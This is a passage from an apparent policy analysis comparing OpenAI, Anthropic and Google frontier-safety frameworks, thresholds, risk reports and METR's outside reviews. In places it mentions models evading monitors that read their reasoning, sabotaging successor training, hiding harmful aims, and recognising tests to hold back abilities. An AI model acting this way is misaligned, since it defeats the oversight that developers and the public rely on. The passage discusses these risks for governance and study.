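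3. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive".
4. A deep dive gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
5. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
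6. The advisory group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
7. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

The advisory group decides whether a model is High, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A score above an indicative threshold is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself make a model High. OpenAI's leaders can also act without waiting for the group, whose advice does not bind them.

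OpenAI separated the two reports to correct a fault in the first version of its policy. Under that version, testers measured a model's dangerous abilities, added the safeguards and ran the same tests again, and the company used the second score to decide whether it could deploy the model. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed". A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but it still has the knowledge, and someone who words the request cleverly may get it out.

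The new version leaves the ability score unchanged and measures each safeguard separately. Testers might time how long the company takes to block a new trick for getting past refusals, or count how many accounts an attacker can open without detection. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had already adopted a similar pair of reports.

### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four grades: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI removed the lower two because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The company could deploy a model that scored low or medium after safeguards, so it did the same thing in both cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the remaining two as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

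A grade belongs in a safety policy, whether OpenAI's or anyone else's, only if some action depends on it. If two neighbouring grades lead to the same action, merging them would not change what anyone does, and the hours experts spend arguing over which one applies are wasted.

The best reply is that grades can give early warning. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats and o1 medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so readers could see that models were getting closer to the High threshold. Safeguards can take months to build, and a company that learns of a problem only when a model crosses the threshold will start building them too late.

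This reply is right that warnings are useful, but they are useful because somebody acts on them, so it doesn't justify a grade that triggers nothing. OpenAI dropped the name "medium" but kept the action, saying it will start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", before any formal finding. It could just as well have called that point "medium" and tied the preparation to it. That would probably have been better for outsiders, who can't easily see when a company privately thinks a crossing is likely.

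### How Anthropic and Google draw their lines

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began in 2023 as a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but whose help was too unreliable, or too easy to find elsewhere, to matter much. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

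In October 2024 Anthropic changed what its ASL numbers meant. From then until it rewrote the policy in 2026, an ASL was a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when the company had to move to a stronger set. This solved a problem with using one number for the whole model, which couldn't show that a model was dangerous in biology but mediocre at AI research. The biology threshold called for stronger protection against both misuse and theft. The first AI research threshold called for stronger protection against theft, together with a written case about the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own.

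Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "critical capability levels". To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then asks for the minimum set of abilities a model would need. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has five:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Help with high-impact cyberattacks.
- Manipulation that systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google describes this one as exploratory.
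- Speeding up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates.
- Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

For each capability level, Google recommends how well a developer should protect the model's weights, using a scale from RAND, and openly weighs the drawbacks of security. It recommends fairly modest security for cyberattack capabilities, partly because defenders can adapt and use AI themselves. It recommends much stronger security for models that can fully automate AI research, and accepts that this may slow innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to build far more dangerous ones.

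All three companies have a threshold for weapons, and at first glance the thresholds look alike.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic (2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deploy them |
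| Google | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

But a model that can coach a biology graduate through growing a pathogen and can't help with spreading it could meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's. Google's wording also differs because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is as well as on what the model knows. The same model could then cross Google's threshold in a year when many groups want such weapons but not in a year when few do. Naming a danger narrows the argument a great deal, but companies can still set different thresholds for it.

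#### Acting before the line

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level as a safety buffer, because a model might otherwise reach the critical level without warning between rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

The plan may be to raise the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from dangerous. Sometimes that will be right, because the test that set off the first alert was too easy. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was making an honest correction or raising the threshold because it was inconvenient.

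In the same version Google introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and cover significant but not severe harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra protection, the model would significantly undermine human control. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk before release, while one at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

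A year after OpenAI cut its scale from four grades to two, Google added levels to its own. The two decisions are consistent because Google specified what to do at each new level.

### Deriving the line from a limit on risk

None of this explains why a threshold belongs at one level of ability and not a little higher or lower. Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a company, or preferably a regulator, should first set a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The company should then work backwards to the level of ability at which a model would exceed that limit.

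A simplified example shows how this could work. Let *R* be the average number of extra attacks a year that a company is willing to accept. Let *N* be the number of people a year who would seriously try to use the model for an attack, *s* the share of them who get past the safeguards, and *u* the amount by which the model raises each one's chance of success. The expected number of extra attacks is *N* × *s* × *u*, so the company stays within its limit as long as:

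*u* ≤ *R* / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company accepts one extra attack per thousand years (*R* = 0.001) and expects ten serious attempts a year. With no safeguards, everyone gets through (*s* = 1), and the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. With safeguards that stop 95% of people (*s* = 0.05), the limit rises to 0.2 percentage points.

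That gives two thresholds. A model that adds less than 0.01 points needs no special safeguards. One that adds between 0.01 and 0.2 needs safeguards that stop more attackers the more it adds, from half at 0.02 points to 90% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.2. Above 0.2, the safeguards in the example are too weak, and the company must find better ones or withhold the model. A capability threshold therefore makes little sense unless it is paired with a safeguard, because the amount of ability a company can tolerate depends on how well it can control how that ability is used.

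The same example shows why so few developers state a number. The company could easily be wrong about *N* by a factor of ten, which would make the threshold wrong by a factor of ten too. Measuring *u* is even harder. Suppose 1% of people would succeed without the model. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%, researchers would need an experiment in which roughly 40,000 people in each group tried to carry out steps towards a weapon, which is not feasible.

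Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. This is sensible because, to make even a rough risk estimate, a company must write down how many attackers it expects and how good it thinks its filters are, and others can then dispute those guesses.

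Most developers have not publicly stated how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm by its size but doesn't say what likelihood of it would be acceptable, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google wants to bring risk to "an acceptable level" and admits that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Developers are probably also silent because a company that published the number of deaths it considers acceptable would have that number quoted in newspapers and, after an accident, in court. Aviation and nuclear regulators do publish such limits, but they are public bodies and don't profit from the flights or the electricity. That is a fairly strong reason for governments to set the limit for AI.

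### Why laws count computation

Legislators have so far mostly used a cruder threshold, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the revoked US executive order.

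The number of operations used in training is a substitute for ability, not a danger in itself, and it has practical advantages over measuring ability directly. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The number also doesn't depend on elicitation. A company that tests its model carelessly may get a reassuringly low score for biology, but the number of operations stays the same. A threshold based on operations also spares thousands of small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

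Both laws use the line to decide who has to look for danger, not whether a model is dangerous. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the line. California reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A US draft bill from June 2026 uses the same revenue figure, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, and would require those developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risk thresholds.

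#### Risk tiers under the EU code

Developers of models above the EU's line can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which uses thresholds tied to specific dangers. Under the code, a developer defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The developer also explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error.

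OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the EU code and the California law. It has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for weapons, and the upper two in each repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. Tier 1 restores a level below High, of the kind OpenAI had removed from its own policy. For weapons, Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than a search engine does, or that give experts minor help. The tiers come with descriptions and examples but no list of safeguards, so Tier 1 is useful mainly for telling a regulator where a model stands, which is a legitimate use for a grade but a different one from deciding what to do.

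The two documents also set different thresholds for how severe a harm must be. In the legal one, a risk counts if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's policy starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would far exceed the legal threshold but fall well below OpenAI's.

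OpenAI offers no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release is more likely to help than testing before it. It offers three tiers for loss of control and, apart from AI self-improvement, calls them exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning.

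A company could fill in all the risk tiers and still not be safe. METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks that is based mainly on the EU code and includes a section for risk tiers. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

#### How a compute line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so a developer could build an equally capable model while staying well below the EU's threshold.

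Training is also no longer the only way to add ability. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers and gives it much of the large model's skill at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI's policy covers a distilled model if its abilities rise unexpectedly, regardless of how much computation its training used. A law that counts training operations could miss that model, depending on whether the count includes the large model's training.

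A compute threshold also covers harmless models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and some of them will train models that are ordinary by then. Lowering the threshold to catch small, dangerous models would cover even more harmless ones. Legislators expected some of this. The European Commission can change the EU's figure, and a California agency has to review the state's definitions every year. But no single figure can fix both errors, because both come from using compute as a stand-in for danger. Regulators can reasonably use compute to decide whose models to examine first, but it is a bad way to decide which of them are safe.

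### A common hazard scale

If companies choose their own thresholds, they can choose convenient ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the US government set them. The proposal says AI has "no common measuring stick" and no agreed safeguards to match each level of risk.

Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST would work with the national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to the models, and check that the safeguards match the level.

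The proposal borrows from two existing scales, the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In both, a grade is meant to trigger an action. A laboratory that wants to work with a more dangerous pathogen needs better containment, and this requirement can be applied without settling whether the pathogen is dangerous in general.

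The comparison is weaker on measurement. Inspectors can sort nuclear facilities largely by weighing the radioactive materials they hold, and a pathogen is much the same in one laboratory as in another. Inspectors can't measure a model's knowledge of virology as directly, and a model can become more dangerous after its rating if someone connects it to better tools. The agencies would have to settle on tests. Six months is not long for that, given that Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and OpenAI says the same of most of its tiers for loss of control.

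Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all measured their models' biology capabilities perfectly, they could still disagree about which models need protection, because they set different thresholds. A shared scale would fix this, but only somebody with authority over all of them can make the thresholds match.

Interest in government grading extends beyond the United States. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks.

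Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) puts more weight on testing and legal powers than on a scale. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI that does AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits as the AI becomes more capable and works more independently. For other dangers, legislators would give governments powers in advance. A government could first demand information, tests or safeguards, then restrict access to computing power if necessary.

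Microsoft proposes that governments build on the standards companies are already developing but make the important decisions themselves. This would be quicker than starting again, but it would also carry over some of the companies' choices about where danger begins. Microsoft's proposal for AI research is closest to the approach in this section because it names one danger and ties the response to how far a system has advanced. But someone would still have to define the levels for its "graduated" limits.

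### What a list of dangers can miss

A threshold protects only against a danger that somebody has thought of and put on the list. That list depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, for example, while Google keeps an exploratory threshold for something close to it, and neither decision follows from a test score. Companies can add categories, and OpenAI reviews its policy at least once a year. Such updates work better for dangers that grow slowly enough for people to notice them than for a new ability that someone misuses in the first month.

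Dangers can also combine. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber abilities that can also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, weakening OpenAI's protection against every other risk. Separate thresholds can miss a combined danger if a model is slightly below each one. OpenAI partly addresses this by also considering less measurable abilities once a model has reached High in any category. The model then needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards must withstand any tendency to undermine them that testers have found.

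The self-improvement category is partly a test of general intelligence, as someone who prefers a single general threshold might also point out. AI that could do all the work of an AI laboratory would need to plan, program, learn from failed experiments and judge which ideas are promising, and those abilities are a large part of what people mean by AGI. But a system could automate AI research and still lack abilities that most definitions of AGI require, so it is still better to ask whether a system can automate AI research than whether it is AGI.

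If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm because attackers can use the other model. Under the second version of its policy, OpenAI may therefore lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms the release, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

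The reasoning is sound for one company considering one release. But if every company reasons this way, each can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, so safeguards weaken even though the threshold hasn't changed. OpenAI's conditions slow this process but can't stop it, because the company that benefits from the exception also judges whether the conditions are met.

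Even without competitors, crossing a threshold doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's advisory group has to decide this by weighing the model's ability, the ways harm could happen, the evidence on each safeguard and the risk from other companies' models, with no formula for combining the four. A threshold can force the group to hold that discussion before a release, but the group still has to reach a conclusion and defend it.

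## The case for overall judgement argued from evidence

People who favour overall judgement think this defence should be the main thing developers have to produce, with test scores as part of the evidence. They doubt anyone can say years ahead which test result should decide whether a model is safe to release, because tests saturate and lists of dangers have gaps. So they want developers to gather everything they know, argue that the risk is acceptable, and let outsiders examine the argument.

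Anthropic adopted much of this view in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that contained its AI Safety Levels. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards the model will then need.

### What version 3 requires

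Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but no longer says it will withhold a model until particular safeguards are in place. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer should now be able to make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry, and separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

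| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
| AI can replace the few hundred specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same, even for well-funded groups |
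| AI has enough access and skill to sabotage, for example, the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk | AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish the findings | Neither states, nor the company's own staff, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

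Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the last column. It argues that if a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a large change for security. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that protection against theft by state-level attackers used to be among Anthropic's future commitments and is now only a recommendation to the industry.

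The research threshold is the most precisely worded of the four. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automated research. If better algorithms and more computation normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in a year, two years of progress in one would multiply it by 81.

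#### Reports and goals

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, the report describes the evidence and the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, states whether the threshold has been crossed, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. It covers every public model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk because of other companies' models.

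The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the total risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report.

Anthropic sets out its plans for improving its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. One goal that Anthropic (2026) gave as an example when announcing the new policy is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Another is to keep a central record of all critical development work and use AI to search it for signs of misconduct by staff or by other AI. Anthropic grades its own progress. It may change a goal, but says it will try not to lower one merely because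 it has failed to reach it.

External review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms, leaving out only confidential details.

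### How a safety case works

A Risk Report only has to show how risky Anthropic thinks a model is, not that it is safe, but its reasoning is structured much like that of a safety case. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims are broken into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check. The argument is easy to neglect. A thousand refused requests in testing are good evidence that a model will refuse such requests in use only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, so the argument has to include a reason to believe this.

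Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case about misaligned models from eight main claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that the models do not have seriously harmful aims that show up everywhere and that Anthropic has somehow missed. Four smaller claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
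- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of tests of the models' behaviour and tendencies.

None of the four supports "very unlikely" on its own, but together they might. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden harmful aims. The model then passes two tests, each of which a harmless model always passes and a harmful one passes a fifth of the time. If the tests are independent, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 5% after the first test and 1% after the second. But if any harmful model that passes one test also passes the other, the second test adds no information and the estimate should stay at 5%.

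A reviewer should therefore ask whether the same flaw could undermine several pieces of evidence at once. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If this claim is wrong, the case still has some support, because Anthropic separately argues that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if a model does have such aims. Someone who rejects one claim can see which others depend on it, which is hard with a single score.

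### Karnofsky's argument for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop this type of policy, so he was partly criticising his own earlier idea. The original hope was that a model would cross a recognisable threshold of danger, and that the company would then add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

Karnofsky came to think there was no single line of this kind. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A company that paused on entering this zone would have little evidence to convince anyone else, and Karnofsky expected it to look alarmist and its competitors to benefit.

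Another part of the argument is that strict commitments distort the work they are supposed to improve. People at Anthropic generally understood the next levels of the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years. Everyone assessing a model therefore knew that a finding that it had reached the threshold could force the company to pause. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but reported feeling enormous pressure to conclude that its models fell short of the threshold.

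The old policy may also have misdirected Anthropic's security work. Security staff put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worried that they had neglected duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

Finally, Karnofsky argues that a policy can motivate work without being ironclad. To stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated mainly because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal. Staff also hesitated to weaken a filter when they would have to explain the change in the next published report. On this view, an achievable goal motivates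 people more than an impossible one.

The filters are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Anthropic built them under the old policy, which was meant to make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so we can't tell how much of the effort came from the public goal and how much from the prospect of a blocked launch. The Roadmap is the first real test of public goals without that prospect.

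### The case against flexible standards

Nobody has defined how strong a "strong argument" has to be. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The people who write the argument work for a company that has spent a great deal on the model and wants to sell it. Even if they are honest, they may find an objection less convincing than an outsider would.

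The old policy left room for the same bias, but it had more fixed requirements. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic once had to make a written case when a model reached the first AI research threshold, which meant it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3 has no threshold that low for automated research, and at the higher threshold that remains, it recommends the strong argument but does not require it.

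Anthropic also sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports, so Williams and Freund conclude that for now it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Review becomes compulsory only if Anthropic itself finds that a model has crossed the research threshold. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic could therefore pass that check by producing its reports on time, even if they were unconvincing.

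Outsiders will also find it harder to catch a broken promise. If a company promises not to release a model that can do X until safeguard Y is working, a journalist who learns that a released model can do X and that Y is missing can report that the company broke its promise. If the company has promised only to publish its view of the risk and to work towards goals that it may revise, neither a weak report nor a missed goal breaks the promise. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but outsiders could not show that it had failed to do so.

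Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that people would react the same way to a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release. They also worry that the other companies with similar policies, 11 at the time, could copy the looser commitments without the reports.

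Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people relied on when they made important decisions, and calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. People dispute how far the old promises bound Anthropic, since they included an exception for what competitors did. But Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. That gives the people who were misled a reason to discount the Roadmap, however sensible its goals are.

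### What can be said in reply

Strict thresholds still require judgement, as OpenAI's use of an advisory group shows, and a company that fears the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold can look for reasons to conclude that it hasn't. Under version 3, Anthropic loses less by admitting that a risk has grown, so it ought to report risks more frankly.

There is some sign that Anthropic is candid in its risk reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after finding a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits to having been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed a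 lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming". That is a notable concession from such a firm critic, although it depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. Anthropic did disclose the gap in its filters, but throughout those eleven months it had not known that one of its main safeguards was incomplete.

Williams and Freund became more favourable to the policy as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its old commitments in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitments and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitments openly and offer something else.

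They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. This criticism is hard to answer because it is consistent with Karnofsky's reasons. Neither promise would force the company to stop while its competitors carried on, and outsiders could check both fairly easily.

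### What outside review has delivered

The objection that Anthropic assesses its own models is much weaker if outsiders review those assessments. Outsiders began doing so before the policy required it. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when it published an independent review by METR alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of its models sabotaging human efforts was very low but not fully negligible. METR also reviewed an unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

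METR has also rejected one of Anthropic's arguments. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR, which had seen confidential material, published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model when a reviewer finds its argument inadequate.

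The August report was a harder test. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling.

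METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's main claim, that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had by then crossed the research threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

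Readers learned from this that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public, which they could hardly have found out otherwise. They still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its wider assessment of Anthropic's research, METR says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was at least able to disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urges Congress to demand the full version.

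The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text. It cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known about the review. Anthropic has since announced better access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. METR also warned after the 2025 trial that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

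Anthropic itself writes in its policy that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and decided which of their safety arguments were adequate. Drug regulation already works roughly this way. A company chooses how to make the case for a new medicine, and a regulator decides whether the company can sell it. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's argument is inadequate, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead.

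## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

A company that ties safeguards to a biological threshold has to know whether a model has crossed it, while someone who keeps a capability profile needs only a fairly accurate score. People who favour overall judgement expect that developers often won't be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they don't want a policy to depend on knowing. Anthropic, which set thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research, has published a good deal about its trouble deciding whether its models had reached them.

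### Why a test can miss a crossing

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation might raise it. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will probably fail if testers give it only one. If they can recognise a correct answer, giving it 20 independent attempts raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. A patient attacker can also try 20 times. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not given the model repeated attempts, or had not let it write out its reasoning before answering. The company believed the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

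The usual remedy is a safety buffer, a gap left below the dangerous level. To set one, testers need some idea of where that level is, which is often what they are trying to find out. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the buffer at a sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A year later the company acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

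Tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use written questions or harmless laboratory work. A model may beat experts on a virology exam and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment, while a model that does worse on the exam may be very good at spotting the mistake that is holding the beginner up.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back an ability, which would make it look safer than it is.

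Most of these problems make it harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. This is awkward for developers, who usually want to show that the ability is absent.

### Biology: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic was already in the position Karnofsky described when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. The safeguards included filters that check both requests and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model.

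Anthropic later explained how it had got into this "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer cite failures as evidence that the risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high, since knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get more evidence, but found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

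#### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of this kind, is an example of slower evidence. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI.

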